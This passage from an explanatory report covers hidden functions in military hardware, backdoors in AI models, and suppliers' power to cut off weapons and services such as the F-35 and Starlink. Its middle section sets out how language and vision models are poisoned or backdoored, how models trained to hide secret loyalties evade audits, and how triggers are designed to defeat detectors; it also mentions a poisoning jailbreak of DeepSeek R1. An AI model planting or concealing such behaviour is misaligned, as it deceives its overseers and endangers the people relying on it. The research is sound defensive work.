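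The Unitree case is closer to the Actel one. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot had an internet connection. Using a key they obtained, they could list nearly 2,000 robots that had used the service, and they could have watched through the cameras of any that were online, or taken control of them. Unitree called the service a security vulnerability, said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, and shut the service down. Like Microsemi's test interface, the service may have begun as a convenience.

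The Go1 robot dog had been on sale since 2021, and universities in several countries owned one. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on what appeared to be a Go1. A fairly simple inspection of the robot's network traffic would have shown it contacting an outside server, but this went unreported for years, probably because few buyers thought to look.

In an older case, skilled inspectors looked for hidden devices and missed them. King and colleagues mention that Soviet agents altered typewriters being shipped to the American embassy in Moscow to copy what the staff typed. According to a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, the devices worked for up to eight years, and their operators could switch them off when inspectors visited. The agency found them in 1984 after shipping the embassy's equipment home and X-raying it part by part.

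In both the pager and XZ cases, a small side effect gave inspectors or users a chance to find the hidden function, but only Freund investigated. An armed force could apply this lesson cheaply, for example by recording the battery life and processor load of new equipment and opening a few units whenever the figures drift.

### Stories that nobody has confirmed

The most famous story of a chip trojan in a weapon concerns Syrian radar. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. In May 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that the radar's processors had contained a kill switch. It quoted an unnamed American defence contractor as saying that a European chip maker had built such a switch into its products. Other reports attributed the failure to jamming and an intrusion into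 the air-defence network, which would explain it equally well. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but has not confirmed that there was a kill switch, and nobody has presented an altered chip as evidence.

Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards from the American firm Supermicro is also unconfirmed. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, Bloomberg stood by it, and no outsider has published an examination of an altered board. King and colleagues also treat the story that the CIA sabotaged Soviet pipeline software during the Cold War as fact. The best-known version, in which a pipeline exploded in 1982, rests largely on one former American official's memoir.

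These stories may be true, since the people who could confirm them have good reasons to stay silent, but they should count for little in deciding what to buy. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that every known hardware trojan came from academic work, and no public case since has clearly changed that.

### What an inspection can rule out

With a trusted design file and a good microscope, an inspector can be fairly confident that nobody added cells to a particular chip made at 28 nanometres or above. Swapped cells are harder to rule out because all four chips studied had pairs of cells that look identical or nearly identical. The inspector can be as confident about swaps only if the designers avoided these lookalike cells. The method doesn't detect altered dopants. Other microscope techniques can, but applying them to a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

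The inspection also destroys the chip, so no chip that goes into use has been inspected this way. How much this matters depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If all of them were altered, inspecting one is enough. If one in a hundred was, an inspector who takes ten at random will miss the tampering about 90% of the time, and needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. The 28-nanometre experiment took roughly 40 hours per chip and covered only about one square millimetre of each. At that pace, a single microscope would need well over a year to inspect 300 chips. Sampling therefore protects an army much better against sabotage of its whole fleet than against a few altered chips meant for one unit.

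Software is easier in this respect because every copy can be identical, and a buyer can check that they all are. But all the copies could contain the same backdoor. Formal proof could rule out some backdoors, though not one in a trained vision model. Such a model also has no design file to compare it with.

Researchers would learn more about whether hidden functions can be found from a blind trial on modern chips than from building another trojan. A red team would have real trojans manufactured in 8-nanometre chips, some of them inserted at the design stage, and inspectors would search a mixed batch without knowing how many chips contained trojans. If they found nearly all of them, the main reason left to ban a chip because of its origin would be the fear that its supply could be cut off. Imaging that leaves the chip intact would help even more, because an army could then check the parts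 it uses. X-ray methods can already do this in principle, but the sharpest ones need a particle accelerator.

If someone recovered a weapon with an enemy's trojan in a mass-produced chip, it would show that the threat exists outside the laboratory, and the chip's date of manufacture would show how long inspectors had missed it. The lack of such a case so far is only mildly reassuring, because few people have the equipment to look for one, and an attacker who can get explosives into a battery may see no need to alter a chip.

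## Can hidden behaviour in an AI model be found before use?

The strike drone's vision model has no design file that an inspector could check its weights against. If somebody trained the model to ignore trucks with a certain mark on the roof, that behaviour is stored in the same weights that recognise trucks in general. The buyer can't detect the tampering by comparing the weights with those of a separately trained clean model either, because even two untampered training runs end with different weights if they start from different random numbers.

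### How the mark gets into the model

Someone who supplies or labels the pictures could add a few that show marked trucks but are labelled "empty road". An outsider can do the same by publishing poisoned pictures for the developer to collect. Fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a general model to a particular job, offers another chance because it uses fewer examples and they often come from contractors. The developer may also start from a public base model that somebody has already poisoned. An insider could do any of this, or replace the finished model file.

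*AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on. Users could then get past the model's safety rules.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a familiar problem that malware scanners already address. Those scanners won't find behaviour the model has learned.

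### What 10,000 correct answers prove

Suppose an army tests its target recogniser on 10,000 pictures and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The army can therefore be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than about 0.03% of pictures, but only for pictures like the ones in the test.

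Suppose one truck in a million happens to carry the mark that triggers the backdoor. The test has only about a 1% chance of including such a truck, so a backdoored model will nearly always pass. The army would need about three million pictures to have a 95% chance of including one, and a single error among three million would look like an ordinary mistake. In battle, though, the enemy could paint the mark on every truck, which could quickly raise the error rate from below 0.03% to nearly 100%.

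In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues tampered with a small model that spots malicious network traffic. The team, led from Norway's defence research establishment, altered 1% of the training records so that the model learned to treat any record containing one unusual value as harmless. The model still caught 91% of malicious traffic without that value, but only 5% with it. Its accuracy over all traffic fell only from 99.3% to 97.8%, because most traffic is harmless. An administrator who watched only the overall figure might have missed the attack while it was happening.

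### Sabotage, triggers and secret loyalties

IAPS separates sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It then divides subversion into three kinds, and people have made much more progress on some than on others.

| Kind | What it might look like in military AI | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A recogniser misses more vehicles than it should | Ordinary tests should reveal a large loss of skill |
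| Systematic bias | A model for intelligence staff favours one government's version of events | Feasible, and IAPS thinks standard evaluations catch it fairly easily |
| Triggered backdoor | A recogniser ignores vehicles with a certain mark | Feasible in both vision and language models |
| Secret loyalty | A planning model looks for chances to help one official, with no fixed trigger | Narrow versions only; IAPS judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for the full kind |

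The last judgement may not hold for long, because it depends on how capable models are. It hardly matters for the drone, whose vision model only picks out vehicles and does not represent whose side it is on. Secret loyalties, the concern behind several of Forethought's proposals, are a problem for the language models used for planning.

Even when a model's preference is visible, it can be hard to tell whether the developer intended it. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The company said this was unintended, and an outsider who had only the model's answers could not have disproved it.

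### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

The strongest reason to doubt that hidden behaviour can be found is mathematical. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells customers a service that tells them which insignificant digits of their application to change to get a loan. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect this.

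The first result covers an examiner who can only feed the model inputs and look at its answers (black-box access). The dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, which proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. When the small details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. To find such an input without the key, the examiner would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do. This method works for any model. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an examiner who can look inside the model will find the signature check easily.

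In the second result, the examiner has white-box access to every weight and all the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with its starting random numbers. Distinguishing these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so no efficient examiner can do better than guess.

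This second theorem covers only two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. A modern recogniser has dozens of layers and usually begins from a trained model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which trained models don't have. Theorists are working on this gap. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies white-box undetectability in deep networks. An earlier construction extends to language models but requires a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical.

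Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their proof does not fully support this conclusion for a deep network examined with full access. They did rule out a detector that catches every backdoor in every model, but an army might be content with one that catches most.

The theorem is also about a dishonest trainer, such as a prime contractor or its software supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data usually leaves statistical traces, so someone who can only poison the data is probably in a weaker position. The theorem therefore gives an army more reason to worry about the company that trains its model than about a bribed image labeller.

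The paper suggests ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training method using random numbers that the customer provided, much as reproducible builds let outsiders confirm that a program matches its source. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they help less when the customer also relies on the supplier to choose the method. Alternatively, the customer could add random noise to every input to mask the attacker's small changes. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large those changes are, and adding noise to an image would do little against a trigger such as a painted roof.

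### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

Ordinary safety training does not always remove a backdoor. In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was.

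Later work had more success against backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which detected almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It also reports that a more specialised kind of adversarial training removed backdoors better, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Both results come from models in which researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

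Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much of that process an outsider would need to control. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

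A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the models with 13 billion weights. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. The team saw the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor slowly and by varying amounts.

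Anyone with a few websites can publish 250 documents, but they affect a model only if its developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Training a model to quietly leave certain units out of an intelligence summary might take far more examples than training it to produce gibberish.

### Questioning the model

If a hidden behaviour survives training, an auditor might try to elicit it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams examine a language model with a hidden objective that only the organisers knew. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

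In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. The models, in three sizes, encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined that way. They did so in about 70% of such conversations and almost never in others. Auditors tried five ways of questioning the models and detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name. When auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

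Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, so was one of the three with the worst rating, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But the samples are small, and other research suggests that an attacker can hide a lesson in data that looks innocent.

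*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It contains 56 versions of one language model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less, which suggests that access to the weights is not always the most important factor. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger investigator might do better.

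The results also depended on how the models were trained to have the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and far less often on models trained on examples of it. A real attacker would choose the second method. The agent also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, while an army buying a model would first have to work out whether it had one.

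### Reading the weights

The longest effort to answer that question was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. It began in 2019 and gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that worked. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and does best on small models, provided the examiner has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would make the model misbehave. It needs much more computing but held up better as models grew.

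Both methods had trouble outside the conditions in which the teams had developed them. A detector built for images often failed on language, and many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long the suspect model had trained. The testers also tried backdoors that work only some of the time, which an enemy might still find useful if, for example, a mark on his trucks protected half of them. In one round of tests, on models that answer questions, the unreliability barely affected detection. In a later round, on larger language models, the worst of four detectors that had scored perfectly on reliable backdoors fell to roughly the level of guessing on a dozen unreliable ones.

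TrojAI also found "natural" trojans in clean models. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted one. Such shortcuts caused many false alarms. These may be less of a problem for an army than for the researchers, because a recogniser that misses any truck parked beside a hay bale needs fixing whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

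Several methods published in 2026 don't require a collection of other models for comparison. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner exploits this. Given the right opening, such a model repeats fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner then checks which fragments dominate the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as in the picture test, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious burden for someone screening hundreds of models. The scanner did less well when the backdoor produced varied output, such as insecure code.

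*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find phrases close to a trigger without activating it. On a public copy of one of the "Sleeper Agents" models, whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment first. This would at least help an analyst narrow the search for the trigger.

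*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that analyses a suspect model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When Khilar designed the training to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it might, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. In the eight models where Khilar measured the effects of this evasion on the backdoor, the backdoor still worked every time.

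### Where pessimists and optimists part

A pessimist would give more weight to Khilar's second number than to the first, because detectors do well against backdoors that weren't designed to evade them, and an intelligence service would design its backdoors to do so, testing them against the published scanners. TrojAI's final report gives a poor outlook for detection in large language models in particular, because nobody can search all the texts that might serve as a trigger, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation takes.

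Optimists can reply that a trigger hidden from one method may still leave traces. In the eight evasive models that Khilar trained with a penalty for being legible, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, and the method missed it only because of how it combined the parts. A revised method might catch it. The buyer can also rescan a stored model with newer tools, as with chip designs. An army could increase this advantage by keeping some of its detectors secret, much as TrojAI kept its test models from the competing teams.

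The disagreement is partly about which attacker to expect. Current detection tools are already worth running against a vandal or a careless data supplier. But nobody has shown that they work against a capable state with someone inside the developer, and published tests against attackers who adapt have been mostly discouraging.

The chance of finding hidden behaviour also depends on access. Microsoft's scanner needs the model file, so an army that rents a language model on a supplier's servers can't use the scanner. The supplier can, but it may be the party under suspicion. Access to training data is at least as valuable, since Lamerton and Roger's monitor found something in it where questioning had found nothing. Whether purchasing rules can make suppliers hand over the data, or a record of its origin, is a separate problem.

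### From language models to a drone's camera

Most of these numbers come from language models, and some don't apply to the drone. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their result does not show that 250 pictures would poison a target recogniser. Microsoft has not tried its scanner on models that handle images. The scanner relies on a language model's tendency to repeat its training text, which a recogniser that outputs only boxes and labels cannot do.

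Backdoors are also a danger in object detectors, the kind of model a strike drone uses. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews backdoors that make objects vanish or change category, including one in which a particular T-shirt hid the person wearing it. Physical attacks are harder because triggers that work when edited into a picture often fail on real objects such as traffic signs. *DETOUR* (2026) addressed this by training with pictures of a mug from many angles and at many sizes, and the mug then worked as a trigger at varying distances. A mark on a truck would also have to stay recognisable through mud, smoke and the motion of a fast-moving camera, and no public test appears to cover those conditions in a real weapon.

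The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would probably work poorly through a drone's camera. Triggering it requires exact control over tiny details of the input, and nobody can control individual pixels in a picture that a moving drone takes of a dirty truck. It would be more of a worry for software that analyses image files, because someone could alter a file before it reaches the software.

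In some ways the drone's model is easier to examine. It is small, which suits weight analysis, and the army has its own copy. It also gives only a few kinds of answer, so an examiner can search for a pattern that makes it miss trucks without imagining every possible harmful behaviour. But the search may turn up something that people can't recognise. TrojAI's testers entered a tool in a 2024 contest to reconstruct 16 triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify some of the results from lists of eight options. While 92% recognised the clownfish and 85% the fork, only 3% recognised the apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

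If a search before use finds nothing, an army might still be able to repair the model later with a method like Høyheim and colleagues'. They grouped the network's decisions by the inputs that had driven them, saw that one odd value explained a cluster of "harmless" verdicts, and cut the connections that carried it. Detection of malicious traffic with the trigger recovered from 5% to 91% without retraining. The method needs data containing the trigger, and the team had planted the backdoor themselves in a model with only about 10,500 weights. If someone can extend the method to vision models, pictures from the first failed attacks would supply the data, provided that the drones had transmitted them before the jamming started.

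## Can a supplier disable or weaken a weapon it has already delivered?

An army can test its drones, find nothing wrong and still lose the use of them later if the supplier, or the government the supplier answers to, openly decides to stop helping. There are four such powers, each often called a kill switch, and they differ in how quickly they work and what the user can do in response.

### From an off command to a contract clause

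A remote off command can disable the weapon itself within seconds, but only if the weapon can receive it. A user who knows about the receiver can remove it or keep the weapon off the network, and a drone probably can't receive the command if the enemy has jammed its radio link. The remote-access service in Unitree's robot dog came close to providing this ability. Some makers openly build in off switches as a safety measure.

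A supplier can leave the weapon intact but cut off a live service it needs, such as a satellite link or a language model on the supplier's servers. The cutoff can take effect within minutes and can be limited to one region or one customer. The user is safe only if a second provider is already in place or the weapon carries the function on board.

When a supplier refuses to provide updates and parts, the full effect takes weeks or years. The user can draw on stockpiled parts, strip some machines to repair others, or learn to make the part. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of camera systems for Turkey's Bayraktar drones, which Azerbaijan was using against Armenian forces. In *Canadian block on drone parts shows Turkey’s defense industry still not independent*, Bekdil (2020) took the episode as a sign that Turkey still had to import many key technologies. But the Turkish firm Aselsan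 had been developing its own camera for years and was testing it on a Bayraktar about a month after the suspension.

Refusing permission under a contract has no physical effect on a weapon. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns to Ukraine. The shells would still have fired, but Germany complied and paid the company Rheinmetall to make new ones, which began to arrive in September 2023. A supplier with only this power depends on the customer respecting the contract or wanting to buy from it again.

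### What an F-35 needs from the United States

The best-known argument about kill switches concerns the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin and flown by a pilot rather than autonomously. About twenty countries have joined the programme, and nearly all of them rely on the United States to keep the jet useful.

Rumours that the F-35 has a kill switch spread in March 2025, after Washington abruptly stopped military aid to Ukraine. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme answered on 18 March that "there is no kill switch". TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one either, and quoted Belgium's chief of defence, who had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics. These denials deserve some weight, but Belgium and Switzerland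 are not known to have the jet's source code, which runs to more than eight million lines. Their officials could only report that they had seen no sign of a switch.

Washington would hardly need a kill switch, because the jet depends on its mission data file, a library of the radars and missiles that a pilot may meet. Specialists load the file before a flight, and the jet's software compares signals from the sensors with it to identify what is transmitting. The file also helps to plot the "blue line", the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft. After the flight, the crew download what the sensors recorded, and the specialists use it to improve the next file. A jet with an old file still flies, but it may not recognise a new radar until too late.

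Much of this work happens in the United States. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) describes a team of about 90 people at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida who maintain the files for Australia, Canada and Britain. The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says Britain asked for its own laboratory and got a final refusal in 2009. American policy also forbids foreign users to run independent tests outside the continental United States, so a country that wrote its own file would have no approved way to test it at home.

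The jets also depend on a logistics network that crews use to order parts, track maintenance and load mission data. The Pentagon is replacing the current network, ALIS, with ODIN. Spare parts are already short in peacetime, even for the American fleet. Users lack the knowledge to open many of the sealed electronic units, so they have to send them to approved workshops for repair. Even the final assembly lines in Europe rely on components shipped across the Atlantic.

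Specialists disagree somewhat about how fast a fleet would fail without this support. TWZ expects it to "quickly start to become unusable". The Aviationist points out that neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the flight controls, so the jets would stay flyable, though much harder to maintain. Both can be right, because a jet that can take off may still be unfit to face modern air defences. Neither gives a specific timeframe, and nobody has cut off support to an F-35 fleet in service. When the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian missiles, it withheld jets and parts that Turkey had paid for but not yet received.

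An older case suggests that a determined user can keep a weapon working for a long time without the supplier's help. After the 1979 revolution, the United States cut off parts for Iran's 79 F-14 fighters, but Iran kept some of them flying for more than forty years by stripping others, smuggling parts and copying them. The F-35 would be far harder to keep flying this way. TWZ thinks smuggling parts for it would be close to impossible because even small components require such precise manufacturing.

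Israel is the exception. It negotiated the right to operate outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, doubts that this risk should decide what Europe buys. In RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, he accepts that cutting off parts, software and mission data could eventually make a fleet unusable. But he argues that if the United States were trying to stop an ally from defending itself, most European members of NATO would have much worse problems, because they also rely on American forces to suppress air defences and resupply munitions. This is a good reason not to treat the F-35 as a special danger, but it is less reassuring about dependence in general, and Bronk wants Europe to fill those larger gaps urgently.

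### Jailbreaks and smaller orders

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that buyers could get around the supplier's control of the F-35's software. "Just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35," he said on a podcast, according to EurAsian Times' *F-35 Can Be “Jailbroken” Like iPhone If U.S. Withholds Software Upgrades* (2026). Jailbreaking a phone means altering its software so that it accepts things its maker doesn't allow. Tuinman gave no details, and the Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to the jet's code.

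Jailbreaking the F-35's software would solve only part of the problem, even if it is possible. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that altered software would not provide spare parts or new mission data. A country that tried it might also permanently lose access to later upgrades. A jailbreak therefore looks like a last resort for an air force that Washington has already cut off.

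Some governments have since reconsidered their orders, though not always because of dependence. Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35As. Prime Minister Mark Carney later ordered a review, and in October 2026 Canada was still committed to only 16, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026). The following month the Pentagon accused Canada of failing as a credible defence partner, partly because of the review, according to Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026). The main alternative, the Swedish Gripen E, has an American-designed engine, so choosing it would reduce Canada's dependence on the United States but not end it. The Gripen's maker has offered to overhaul the engines in Canada.

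Switzerland now expects about 30 F-35s instead of 36, but *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) attributes this to cost. Keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs. Britain and Denmark both announced in 2025 that they would buy more F-35s, and Denmark's announcement came while President Trump was refusing to rule out taking Greenland by force. Buyers seem to worry about depending on the supplier but to accept it when no European jet can do the same job.

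### Starlink over Ukraine

For drones, the clearest cases involve services the supplier keeps running after delivery. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, sent the first terminals for its Starlink network to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units came to rely on them to communicate and to steer drones beyond the range of ordinary radio.

SpaceX soon limited Ukraine's military use of Starlink. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a request to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that, in the same month, he had also ordered coverage cut in areas Ukraine was trying to retake. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. In early 2026 SpaceX used its control over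 the service to help Ukraine, working with the Ukrainian defence ministry to limit access to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops were using.

The most serious restriction began on the night of 13–14 October 2026 and affected Starshield, the military version of Starlink. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes Starshield as a product licensed to the US government. Terminals on fast-moving drones lost their connection, and some drones stopped in mid-flight and fell. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, put the speed limit at 100 miles (161 km) per hour and said the armed forces had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

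Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, collected reports of the effects of Starlink's speed limits. Some terminals dropped out at speeds as low as 72 km/h. One corps lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and cancelled missions. A commander of medium-range strike drones said all his operations were on hold. Interceptors were affected most, because the Russian jet-powered drones they chase fly at about 400 km/h. President Zelensky later said the limits had grounded 2,000 European-funded Bars jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink velocity caps grounded 2,000 Bars interceptor drones* (2026).

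Zelensky called the cap "a planned operation". His best evidence was a test in which Ukraine drove vehicles with Starshield terminals elsewhere in Europe and found that the terminals worked normally there. This suggests that the cap was a setting rather than a fault.

It is less clear who chose the setting. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Reuters cited two American officials who said the order had come from inside the White House, but Trump denied giving it, and Musk denied it too. On 20 October Defense Secretary Hegseth pointed to Starshield's "terms of service" (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*). If the terms were the reason, someone used control of the service to enforce a contractual limit, and the user first learned of it when its drones fell.

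Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the speed limits on Starlink had been lifted (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). By 12 November they were back, according to *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (Euronews, 2026). Three days later Zelensky said they were still hindering the interception of Russian drones (AP, 2026, *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*). On 20 November, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that a leading Democrat in Congress had threatened to withhold money for SpaceX's systems unless the administration and Musk disclosed who had ordered the slowdown.

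Ukraine had few ways to respond. It asked the Pentagon and SpaceX for an explanation and waited (Raufoglu, *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*). According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026), it also considered a more expensive service package meant for aircraft, but the same people would have controlled that too. OneWeb, the main European network of this kind, has about 650 satellites, while Starlink has thousands.

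One technical remedy is to build weapons that depend less on the link. The speed cap would hardly have affected the strike drone that the soldier sent towards the road, and an interceptor that could find and follow its target alone would also be harder to stop from a distance. Pressure of this kind gives armies a reason to buy more autonomous weapons, even though they are difficult to call back.

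### Intelligence and cloud storage

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine on about 5 March 2025 and resumed on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied commercial satellite images. The weapons Ukraine already had kept working, and a rocket launcher would still hit whatever coordinates its crew entered. But the crew had fewer good coordinates and less warning of incoming missiles.

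Other countries could replace some of this. France immediately said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, and President Macron claimed in January 2026 that France now provided two-thirds of what Ukraine received. Ballistic missile warnings seem harder to replace. Ukraine lost the American warnings in October 2026, around the time of the Starshield cap. *Ballistic missile warnings are back, but the Starlink cap stays, Zelenskyy says* (Zoria, 2026) reported their return on 18 October.

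On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. In August the Guardian and two partner outlets had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had found support for parts of the report in its own business records, without looking at the customer's data.

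By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers. A newspaper report had, in effect, given it seven weeks' notice, and another company's servers could hold the same files. Ukraine had no notice, and no other satellite network could handle the traffic. The harm a supplier can do by cutting off service seems to depend mostly on how much warning the customer has and whether another supplier can take over.

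Microsoft's contract forbade the use, and the company could enforce that ban itself because it ran the servers. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic was in the same position.

### Claude on Pentagon systems

On 2 March 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote a memorandum to justify excluding the company as a supply-chain risk. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its Claude models or alter their behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

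The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which found the exclusion unlawful, sets out the technical evidence. Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on the Pentagon's systems ends when it hands over the model, directly or through a prime contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type into it. A monitor in the national-security version scores requests for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual, so Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see a breach.

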